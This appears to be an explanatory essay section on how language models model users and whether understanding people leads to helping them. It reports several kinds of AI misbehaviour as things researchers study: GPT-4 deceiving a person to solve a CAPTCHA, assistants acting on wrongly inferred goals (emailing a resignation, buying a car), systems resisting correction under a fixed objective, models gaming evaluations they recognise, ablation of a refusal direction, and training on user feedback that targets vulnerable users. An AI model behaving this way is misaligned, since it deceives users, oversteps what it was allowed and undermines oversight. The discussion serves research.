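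Holmov and colleagues measured the model's assumptions about a user, which may be false. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) compared a model's representations of written taste profiles with the genres that 1,500 users had reviewed most. A probe picked the right genre 44.9% of the time, whereas always guessing romance would have been right 53% of the time. The probes in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) measure what a model assumes a user wants, such as emotional support, rather than what the user actually wants.

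### Can social skill advance or be held back on its own?

Scores on social tests generally rise with general ability. Scores on Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench, a 2023 test in which models rate the intensity of characters' emotions in a dialogue, correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In Trott and colleagues' sample, models with ten times as many parameters scored about eight percentage points higher on the false-belief task. These correlations don't prove that the skills are the same, because almost every ability improves as models grow, and two separate skills could therefore rise together.

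In finer comparisons, skill at reading people does not always track general ability. On the benchmark *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored 88.9 on false-belief stories and Llama-3.3 70B only 58.9, but on stories about social blunders the older and generally weaker Llama model led by 79.8 to 73.3. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) followed several families of open-weight models and found that reading comprehension had improved more than theory of mind. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved comprehension further but tended to lower scores on the harder theory-of-mind tasks.

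If social skill were simply general reasoning applied to people, models that reason at length before answering should do better at it, as they do in mathematics. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. HiToM has nested beliefs ("Anna thinks that Ben thinks…"), ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The accuracies of three pairs were:

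| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o3 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 0.607 | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.549 | 0.586 | 0.680 |
| ToMATO | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| ToMBench | 0.797 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.754 | 0.775 |

More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On HiToM, o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. Gong and colleagues suggest that long deliberation about people tends to add noise because it has few intermediate steps that a model can check. They also found that reasoning models worked backwards from multiple-choice options, trying to justify one of them. When they removed the options from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.691.

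Part of the effect may come from answers being cut off. The researchers capped most outputs at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that cap would fall. Stopping a small Qwen model's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its accuracy from 0.481 to 0.706, which could mean either that long reasoning hurts accuracy or that the cap had been cutting off answers. Short reasoning did help models that normally answer at once, and GPT-5's results in the strategy games show that a later reasoning model can do well. The evidence supports the narrow claim that training in mathematics and programming does not automatically improve theory of mind.

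Targeted training can improve a model's social skills with little effect on its other abilities. In the Tencent experiment with simulated emotions, a small model became much better at emotional support while its mathematics and programming scores hardly changed. Developers probably don't need a more intelligent model to make a chatbot more perceptive.

Holding the skill back is harder, and researchers have so far separated it only from something else. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, asked whether training a model not to claim consciousness also damages its understanding of other minds. They averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and took the difference as the direction associated with refusal, r (scaled to length 1). They then removed that direction from the activations x:

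x′ = x − r(r · x)

The models stopped refusing on safety grounds and rated their own consciousness 2.1 points higher and their own agency 2.9 points higher. Their accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 points, none of which was statistically significant. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports changes of −1.43 and +0.17 points on two of the same tests, also not significant.

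Developers can probably discourage a chatbot from claiming to be conscious without making it worse at reading users. The evidence comes from three small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the 4.2-point drop was close to statistically significant, so a modest effect remains possible. The experiment also left general knowledge unchanged, so it does not show that theory of mind is separable from general ability. Showing that would require an intervention that lowered one without lowering the other.

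Researchers have some hints about where to intervene in a model to change how well it reads people. Nguyen describes studies in which linear probes found characters' beliefs in a model's activations, and steering with those probes changed how well the model answered false-belief questions. But a model that could no longer track what each person knows would struggle with novels, contracts and code reviews as well as with users' feelings.

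### What commercial demand adds

Much of the basic skill of reading people seems to come from scale and human text. In Trott and colleagues' sample, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to behave as an assistant, did not predict accuracy on the false-belief task, and the untuned version of the best model did about as well as the tuned ones. Holmov and colleagues found that independently trained models represent their users in geometrically similar ways, most likely because they learned from similar human writing. Even if a company stopped all work on emotional intelligence, each larger model it built would probably still be better at reading people.

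Commercial demand has more influence on whether a model uses the skill. GPT-4.1 could play the employee game as well as people, but only when prompted to reason about its opponent. The Tencent experiment suggests that training on users' emotions can make that kind of attention a habit. Holmov and colleagues cite evidence that leading models already adjust their behaviour to what they infer about the user, and rarely mention it. The title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that some commercially valuable abilities, such as persuasion, may not depend on the skill.

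Demand also leads companies to give models more information about each user. A memory of months of chats gives a model far more evidence about a person than a single conversation does, and a company can add that memory to an existing model without improving the model's theory of mind.

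## How modelling people helps a system learn what they want

The best argument for building systems that read people well is that people rarely say exactly what they want. A user who writes "my first heating bill in this flat is terrifying" has not asked for anything. *Implicature in Interaction*, a 2025 study of indirect requests, sorts such remarks by whether they seek information, seek guidance or express a feeling. This one could be doing any of the three, so a system has to infer which before it can help.

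Street describes this as a problem of goal specification, turning a person's loose aims into something a system can pursue. Goal specification fails when the system meets the stated objective but misses the intended outcome, a risk whenever designers write a reward function or users type a request. Training on human feedback only partly solves the problem because it generalises from thousands of people. Street suggests that a system could counteract some of that averaging by inferring what a particular user means from the current conversation.

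### Inferring a goal and deciding whether to ask

Street's example is a user who types "Help me file my tax return". She may want to find a tax adviser, complete the return herself or learn how filing works. Bayes' rule shows how a system should update its estimate as it learns more:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) · P(goal)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the user adds that she went freelance this year, and the system then finds in its memory that she uploaded a folder of invoices last week.

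| Goal | Prior | Chance she would mention going freelance | Probability after the remark | Chance she would upload invoices | Probability after the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an adviser | 20% | 50% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| Complete the return | 50% | 20% | 31% | 80% | 95% |
| Learn how filing works | 30% | 40% | 38% | 2% | 3% |

Each value in the fourth column is the prior times the chance of the remark, divided by the sum of these products. The products are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, and their sum is 0.32. The remark leaves the system less certain than before. The invoices, treated as independent evidence, then make it almost certain.

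Whether the system should act or ask depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability of the most likely goal. Suppose that helping with the right goal is worth 1, pursuing the wrong one loses L, and a question costs c in time and annoyance. Acting is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and asking is worth 1 − c if she answers accurately. So the system should ask when

(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

Let c be 0.1. If a wrong guess only wastes a reply (L = 0), the system should ask after the freelance remark, when p is 38%, but go ahead after seeing the invoices. If it is about to submit the return to the tax authority, where a mistake would do more harm (L = 5), it should ask even when p is 95%, and act without asking only when p is above about 98%.

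Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it shows how theory of mind contributes. The chances in the third and fifth columns are predictions of what a person with a given desire would say or do. A system that gets these predictions wrong can become confident in the wrong goal and stop asking questions when it still should.

### Preferences as evidence of beliefs and desires

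The same reasoning applies to training. A standard reward model learns which of two responses a rater preferred, but not why. One proposal is to treat each choice as evidence of the belief b and desire d behind it:

P(b, d | choice) ∝ P(choice | b, d) · P(b, d)

Suppose a rater prefers an answer that says coughing can stop a heart attack. An ordinary reward model would then score such answers higher. A system that modelled the rater could infer that she wants to survive a heart attack and wrongly believes that coughing would help. It could then correct her mistake and give her advice that would improve her chance of surviving.

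Knowing the reason for a preference also helps when circumstances change. A reward model is usually fixed after training, while people's preferences vary with what they know and how they feel. If a user wanted short replies because she was at work, she may want longer ones at the weekend. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes a user model that would keep several competing explanations of a person's behaviour and revise them over many conversations, rather than treat every pattern as a fixed trait.

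Inferring what a person wants from a single choice is difficult because the choice fits many explanations. The rater may be mistaken about coughing, or she may know the facts and have liked the kinder tone. A system that is free to attribute false beliefs to people can also dismiss any inconvenient preference as a mistake. Developers would need further evidence to tell these cases apart, such as whether the rater changes her choice after learning the facts.

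### Assistance games

Assistance games extend the tax example to a whole series of actions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", and Alan Fern and colleagues had described a similar idea in 2014. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define such a game as one in which a human H and an assistant R share a reward that depends on a goal, θ. At first, only the human knows θ. The two try to maximise

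J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The human can choose actions in the light of θ, but the assistant has to work from what it has seen so far.

The reward in this game depends on achieving the goal, whereas in ordinary training from feedback it depends on a rater's approval. The assistant gains nothing by persuading the human that a bad result is good, but it gains from asking a question if the answer will improve its later actions.

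Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helped a player build a house without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earned a point, and doing so incorrectly lost one. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong. The researchers instead trained a network to predict the goal and the player's next action, and used those predictions to plan what the assistant should do. With a simulated player, this assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158.

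The method needs a realistic human model to train with. Simulated players that pursued the goal almost perfectly were poor predictors of real people. After three minutes, one had completed 79% of a house, while real players had completed 25%. Combining planning with imitation of five real people gave better results. This supports a specific version of the hopeful claim, that an assistant can learn to help more effectively if its training includes an accurate model of how people behave.

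Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

The approach's safety depends on the assistant and the human sharing the same reward. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, and warned that this could give it a reason to stop the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

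Conversation is harder than Minecraft, where the player could see a finished plan and the training software could score every block against it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a simulated user a written task and having another language model judge whether the conversation accomplished it. For programming, hidden tests could represent the goal and reward an assistant for fixing bugs the user would never notice. But someone deciding whether to leave her boyfriend has no such plan, and may work out what she wants only by talking about it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives both players efficient ways to learn over repeated interactions, but it also assumes that the human starts out knowing the goal.

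### Does better inference produce better help?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from programming, where tests can check the result. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that models the developer. The second agent reads past sessions, builds a profile of the developer's goals and habits, and advises the first when an instruction is unclear. On a benchmark with vague instructions, simulated users and records of earlier sessions, the pair solved 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) On a benchmark without such records, the pair solved 63.4% and the coding agent alone 51.9%. The smaller gain suggests that much of the benefit on the first benchmark came from the developer's history.

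Flattery cannot explain these gains, because software tests decided whether each task was solved. Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their daily work for three weeks. The developers accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions in full or in part.

Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, trained a decoder to answer questions about a speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions from the activations of small Llama models. They then ran the process in reverse, adjusting the model until its activations expressed a chosen mental state, such as the belief that the other party badly needs water. They tested the method on a set of negotiations over food, water and firewood for a camping trip.

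Other language models compared the replies of the adjusted and original models. They judged the adjusted model's replies closer to what the human negotiator had said in 67% of decided comparisons for the model with 3 billion parameters, and 63% for the one with 8 billion. Jafari and colleagues took the mental states from human annotations, so the result shows how a model can perform when given a correct reading of a person. Getting that reading is harder, and in a separate test the decoder for the larger model identified the belief, desire and intention together only 15.2% of the time. Similarity to the human negotiator's replies is also a weak measure of helpfulness, and the researchers acknowledge that human judges would have been more reliable than language models.

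Inference can also help people who have not yet decided what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a model trained to help users discover their intentions as they write. In a study of 75 people writing stories, poems or essays, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with special instructions. Users of the trained model also spent less time. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person, so the ratings alone are weak evidence.

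An assistant can also complete a task without understanding the user. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) scored 20 assistants separately on whether they completed a simulated user's task and whether they met the user's needs along the way. The assistants had their highest average task score, 78.71, and their lowest average needs score, 37.13, with users who doubted themselves. These users wanted the assistant to check a fact they were unsure of against their records, but an assistant could complete the task correctly without doing so.

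All of these studies evaluated the help either by the end of the session or by testing the finished work. A stronger test would measure whether people still endorse the help after living with its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) moves training in this direction by simulating those consequences. A user, who may be another language model, talks to a chatbot, makes a decision and sees a simulated outcome before giving any feedback. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a laptop's battery life might get a good rating at the checkout but a poor one after the buyer's first long flight. This approach suits purchases better than break-ups, because it is easier to simulate whether a battery will last than whether someone will be glad she left her partner.

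### Recognising people in danger and people who are dangerous

An accurate reading of a user is sometimes a reason not to do what they ask. Street points out that people can have uninformed or harmful desires, and that a system may have to thwart a goal it has inferred perfectly. Inferences can also help protect a user, for example when a system detects that they are in crisis or are a child.

The available measurements support only modest confidence. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long exchange, and probes for age and other user characteristics were less accurate on real conversations than on invented ones.

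Detectors for rare conditions also produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every 10,000 conversations involve a crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 90 conversations and wrongly flags 495, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. That is accurate enough to justify asking a gentle question or offering a helpline number, but not calling the police. As in the tax example, the more harm a mistaken response would do, the more certain the system has to be.

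AI agents that shop, negotiate or answer email for people will also need to recognise scammers and hostile agents. Current models often let an attacker try one approach after another in the same conversation without becoming more suspicious. Some people argue that better theory of mind would help defenders more than attackers, because spotting hostile intent requires recognising a pattern, while manipulating someone requires sustaining and adapting a deception. The defender can also stop replying.

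This argument leaves out how many chances the attacker gets. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attempts. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts without penalty has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. If the first detection permanently excludes the attacker, the chance falls to 5%. The detector is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes from what the defender does after a detection.

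Deception can succeed without sustained effort. Street cites GPT-4 getting a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software, by claiming to be a human with a visual impairment. Modelling the other side can also help someone evade inspection, as the game between an employee and an inspecting employer suggests.

Attackers can also exploit a defender's reliance on its impression of the user. Researchers have changed whether a model refuses a request by changing the intent it attributes to the user, and an attacker might do the same from outside the model by posing convincingly as a harmless customer. Recognising users' intent therefore helps defenders more than attackers mainly where defenders can check claims against independent records and penalise failed attempts. An experiment could test this by improving the theory of mind of attackers and defenders equally and measuring which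 side gains.

### Wrong inferences and second thoughts

A system that infers unstated goals can infer ones the person does not have. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested this on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, where a model had to work out a person's true goals from answers to questions. Depending on the puzzle and prompt, Gemma-4-26B added goals the person did not have in 16–44% of its answers, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19–53%. On the block puzzle, Mistral-Small-24B did so in 78% or 88%. Faulty inference did not cause all of these errors, because another language model played the person and sometimes gave incorrect information.

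Mistakes like these matter more once a system can act. Street imagines an assistant that takes a user's complaints about their boss as a wish to resign, and emails their resignation. Another user says they badly want an expensive car, and the assistant buys it when the user meant to start saving. In both cases the system reads the emotion correctly but misjudges what the person wants done.

Asking first is the obvious safeguard, but it has a drawback that the tax example doesn't show. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations contained a planted mistake that broke one of the stated requirements, such as a two-week wait for a lock that had to be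 installed within a week.

The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, but people also spent less time reviewing the recommendation (55 seconds on average, down from 81). They accepted correct recommendations unchanged more often (76%, up from 61%), but they also accepted faulty ones more often (52%, up from 39%). Some of this increase may be reasonable, because the recommendations now fitted their preferences better. But people who had answered questions pointed out mistakes only 23% of the time in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% of the time elsewhere. A system that asks good questions therefore has more reason to check its own answer, because the user may not check it.

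Even a correct inference about what someone wants now may not match what they would want after more thought. OpenAI's current policy addresses this problem. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026 with a new version of its rules for model behaviour, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". A new subsection of the rules explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. The policy thus requires the kind of user modelling that the hopeful claim recommends, although a system that models a user's intentions well may still not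 act on them.

Under OpenAI's updated Model Spec, a model should neither obey users literally nor pursue their immediate approval. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the rules also warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not act as if they had already decided not to send it.

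This gives inference a limited role. The system could tell the sleepless user that the quarrel may look different in the morning and offer to help her think it through then. It could not quietly steer her towards staying with her boyfriend, even if it predicts that she would eventually be glad. The distinction is less clear when the system has to choose which considerations to mention, since that choice can steer her too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

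## Whether understanding human values leads a system to act on them

A system can work out exactly what a person wants and still do something else. This is the main objection to the claim that social and user-modeling skills help alignment, since a better model of people only helps them if the system uses it for their benefit.

The objection takes its usual name from "The genie knows, but doesn't care", an essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Bensinger imagines a person who asks a superintelligent system to fulfil their values, with disastrous results. The system understands the request but acts on the slightly wrong objective its programmers gave it.

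A standard model of decision-making shows the distinction:

a* = argmaxₐ E[U(outcome) | a]

The system predicts the results of each action a and picks the action with the highest expected score on its objective, U. Knowing more about people improves the predictions but doesn't change U. If U goes up by one point for every minute the sleepless user keeps typing, a system that reads her moods better will earn more points. In this debate, "caring" about something roughly means it is part of U. The formula is an idealisation, since language models don't contain an explicit U.

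Bensinger's argument also depends on the programmers setting the objective before the system is clever enough to understand what they meant by it. Once the system understands, it judges any proposed correction by the objective it already has, so it has no reason to accept the correction.

### The dispute over value misspecification

Eliezer Yudkowsky's older parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how an objective can go wrong. In it, a device called the Outcome Pump grants wishes. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user wishes for her to be far from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would satisfy the wish. The device has a button for users who regret their wish, and it treats any future in which someone presses the button as extremely bad. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it.

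Chatbots rarely behave like this. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett distinguished understanding human values from two further problems. The first is specifying them, which means producing a usable function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. The second is making an AI care about maximising that function. According to Barnett, GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the specification problem, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

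Barnett claimed that MIRI had also expected specification to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, MIRI's Nate Soares called a scene in *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

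Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected this argument in the comments on Barnett's post. He had always thought that predicting what people will approve of would be the easy part for a superintelligence. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and nobody knows how to put even something simple there reliably. He compared GPT-4's good answers to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful parts but were never the obstacle to building one.

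Another critic pointed out that a programmer could also specify human values with a short program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. But this program would not make a powerful system act on the answer. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's understanding can be part of the system that makes the decision. That difference is real, but it still leaves open how to connect the model's understanding to the system's decisions.

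Yudkowsky conceded that language models were slightly good news, since developers might find a way to make readable human sentences an essential part of a system's thinking. But he thought the rise of deep learning was much worse news, because it produces systems that are so hard to understand. He also thought that human text would not teach the values most needed in a powerful system, such as having little impact on the world and accepting correction, because people do not live by them. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people do write about these ideas.

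Vojta Kovarik took a position between the two sides. Kovarik thought that current language models care about people's preferences, but that the problem was always to make powerful systems care robustly. A system that cared robustly would have no competing aims, would not mistake people's approval for what they value, and would keep its values when it pursued a goal hard and for a long time. Kovarik would be more optimistic if developers could build models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) without separate filters.

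A year later, Barnett regretted the careless wording and restated the main point. Around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected a system to pursue a flawed goal to its literal extreme, but language models usually do what users mean. This is evidence about how models behave as well as what they know, and it counts against the idea that today's chatbots are like a literal-minded genie. However, developers can also misspecify the training signal, as when they reward approval and get flattery. In that case the user's wish is clear enough, but the training objective is wrong in much the way the genie story describes.

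### Whether a richer concept is an easier target

Bensinger argued that a system's understanding of human values is likely to improve faster than its caring about them. A false belief tends to cause mistakes on many tasks, so almost any training will correct it, but bad values need not cause any mistakes in physics or economics. The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise false statements, and can give more detailed feedback as the model improves. For instance, they could train a model never to lie and then teach it the exceptions.

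Bensinger replied with a hypothetical AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose its actual goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that acting like a diamond maximiser is the best way to do so. It would behave just as well in training as a system with the intended goal, so training would not favour either one. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) likewise notes that an agent trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal.

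The best reply to Bensinger's original argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he points out that developers now train models on a vast amount of human writing before training them to act as assistants, so the models already have some grasp of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Later training only has to connect a model's behaviour to these existing concepts, and a richer concept may be easier for training to target. Carlsmith accepts that a model could have the concepts without being motivated by them.

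Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more exact version of the question in the discussion of Barnett's post. What matters is how simple the intended goal is compared with its rivals, given what the model already knows. Let K(g | W) be the number of bits of extra information needed to specify a goal g to a model with knowledge W. Suppose that training favours simple goals, and that human values, h, and a rival goal, r, lead to equally good behaviour in training. In an idealised case, the odds of getting human values are

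P(h) / P(r) = 2^(K(r | W) − K(h | W))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values take 50 bits to specify and "win the rater's approval" takes 20. The odds are then about a billion to one that a system will pursue approval rather than human values. If a richer understanding of people cuts these figures to 12 and 10, the odds fall to four to one. But if it cuts both by ten bits, to 40 and 10, the odds don't change. Better knowledge of people makes approval easier to specify too, so it improves the odds only if it narrows the gap between the two figures.

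Developers can include training examples where seeking approval and serving the user call for different answers, such as when a confident user is wrong, and reward the answer that serves the user. These examples make it less likely that the system learns to seek approval, and the closer the odds between the two goals are to begin with, the fewer examples it takes to reverse them. But many other goals might fit the training equally well, and developers would have to rule out enough of those too.

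Models also learn about liars, flatterers and villains from human writing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger describes misaligned personas, harmful characters that a model can take on, as the main problem of this kind in practice so far. Hubinger's estimate of the probability that learning to predict text would by itself produce a model with dangerous goals has fallen from 5–10% to 1–5%. If that is right, most of the danger comes from later training, where developers also have the most control.

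Developers could test the reply by training two models with similar general ability, but removing much of the writing about ethics and relationships from one model's training data. Both would then get the same training as assistants, using only cases in which the most popular answer is also the best for the user. Developers would then test both models on cases where the most popular answer is not the best one. If the model with the fuller data, and so the richer concept, more often chose what was best for the user, that would support the reply. If it were only better at winning approval, that would support the objection. Developers would have to keep the models from recognising the test, since a model that aimed for approval would also behave well if it detected that it was being graded.

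Understanding could also change a system's goals through reflection, as when someone learns how an animal lives on a factory farm and stops eating meat. Ward suggests that a self-aware AI might examine and change its own goals, but knew of no work that had tested for this. Reflection could also lead a system to drop values that its developers intended it to keep.

### What models do with what they understand

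*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tested whether models that recognise a person's situation give advice that fits it. Its 400 messages are from imaginary people in more than 80 regions and are based on conditions documented by the United Nations and human rights organisations. In each message, the person asks for help without stating the main obstacle. In one, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban might tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

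The researchers showed 200 of the messages to people who knew the region concerned, and they recognised the writer's situation in 94.5% of cases. Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5. It judged whether each reply showed an understanding of the situation, whether the person could follow the advice, whether the tone was fitting and whether the advice was safe. Physical harm includes injury and arrest, while social harm includes punishment by family or an employer. Higher scores are better in every column of this selection:

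| Model | Understanding | Usable advice | Tone | Avoids physical harm | Avoids social harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 3.87 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.38 | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 1.68 |

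All 15 models scored lower on usable advice than on understanding, by 24% on average. The gap was only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, so it is shrinking as models improve. Safety is improving less. No model averaged more than 3.08 across the two harm scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on usable advice, but its average harm score was slightly worse.

Some of the mistakes were serious. When a child in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models suggested mindfulness and clear communication with his father. They advised a North Korean teenager who had found a suspicious device to contact the authorities.

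Iranmanesh and colleagues emphasise that the gap between tone and safety grows as models improve, with a correlation of 0.96 between the gap and a model's overall score. This is less alarming than it sounds, because average harm scores ranged only from 1.91 to 3.08 while tone scores ranged from 2.13 to 4.76, so the size of the gap mostly reflects tone. The strongest models are still generally safer than the weakest. Users nevertheless have reason to worry, because a caring tone makes advice more convincing without making it proportionately safer.

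The scoring may also exaggerate the difference between understanding and safety. The judge assessed understanding using a list of constraints it could find in the message, but it assessed harm against a stricter standard, the full hidden situation. The comparison between understanding and usable advice is fairer because the judge used the same list for both.

HearsayBench is better evidence that models do not always apply what they understand than that their objective is something other than the person's good. Iranmanesh and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to an assumption, common in the text that models learn from, that the police are neutral and the courts work. In terms of the formula, the model may have failed to predict what would happen if the person took its advice, even if its objective was sound.

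### Understanding and kindness in people

Two meta-analyses found that theory of mind is only weakly related to good behaviour in children. One of them, *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016), combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with better theory of mind were more likely to help, cooperate with and comfort others (r = 0.19). The correlation was about as strong for understanding thoughts as for understanding emotions, and slightly stronger from the age of six.

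*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found that theory of mind correlated with lying at r = 0.23. The correlation was strongest for keeping up a lie once told and weakest for lying spontaneously. Theory of mind seems to have more to do with how well children lie than with whether they choose to.

Both correlations are small. If the scores are normally distributed, then of two children picked at random, the one with better theory of mind will be more prosocial about 56% of the time and will score higher on lying about 57% of the time. This difference is too small to show that theory of mind contributes more to lying than to kindness, especially as the correlations come from different studies. Lee and Imuta also found no significant difference between theory of mind's correlation with selfish lies and its correlation with kind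 ones, such as praising an unwanted present. A chatbot that flatters a user to cheer her up is telling a kind lie.

The comparison with AI is loose, because affection, discipline and the desire to be liked also shape how children behave. Children also develop many other abilities alongside theory of mind, so a correlation cannot show that theory of mind changed their behaviour. The studies also provide no evidence about systems that read people far better than any child does. But they are evidence against the idea that understanding others reliably produces kindness, because the link is weak even in children, who have many other reasons to be kind.

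Psychopathy is the extreme case, in which a person may know what others feel but have little concern for them. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI with only cognitive empathy would be similar. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes considers a proposal to train powerful agents by reinforcement learning. He argues that such an agent would be somewhat like a human sociopath, cooperating with people while that benefits it and betraying them once it doesn't.

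The comparison with human psychopaths depends on motive as well as a lack of empathy. Psychopaths exploit people because they want something from them, such as money or status. A chatbot that felt nothing and had no such aims would have no motive to exploit anyone. But a developer can give it one by training it to keep people talking or to sell them something, and it would then have a reason to misuse its social skills.

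Concern for others also doesn't require sharing their feelings. A calm surgeon who is committed to a frightened patient's recovery may serve that patient better than one who is distressed too. Developers could aim for a similar commitment in AI. Making a model seem to have feelings is no substitute, since the models that researchers trained to sound warmer made more mistakes, especially with sad users. Byrnes's warning applies most directly to agents that learn mainly from rewards, and less to models that first learn from human writing. But the more reinforcement learning developers add to such models, the more the models' behaviour will depend on what the rewards encourage.

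## How modelling people feeds flattery, persuasion and manipulation

To influence a person, a system infers something about them, chooses a message, observes the response and adjusts. A chatbot trained to keep the sleepless user coming back might infer that she is lonely, take her side against her boyfriend, see that her next message is longer and friendlier, and then take her side more firmly. A good tutor follows the same steps for a pupil's benefit.

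The user model matters most when the system infers and chooses. Observing and adjusting can also happen outside the conversation, when developers train the system on many users' ratings. The system can then learn an approach that works on most people without representing why it works. It needs a user model only if different approaches work on different people.

### Training that singles out vulnerable users

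Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first clear demonstration of what happens when they do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They trained it in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The researchers built four settings:

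| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
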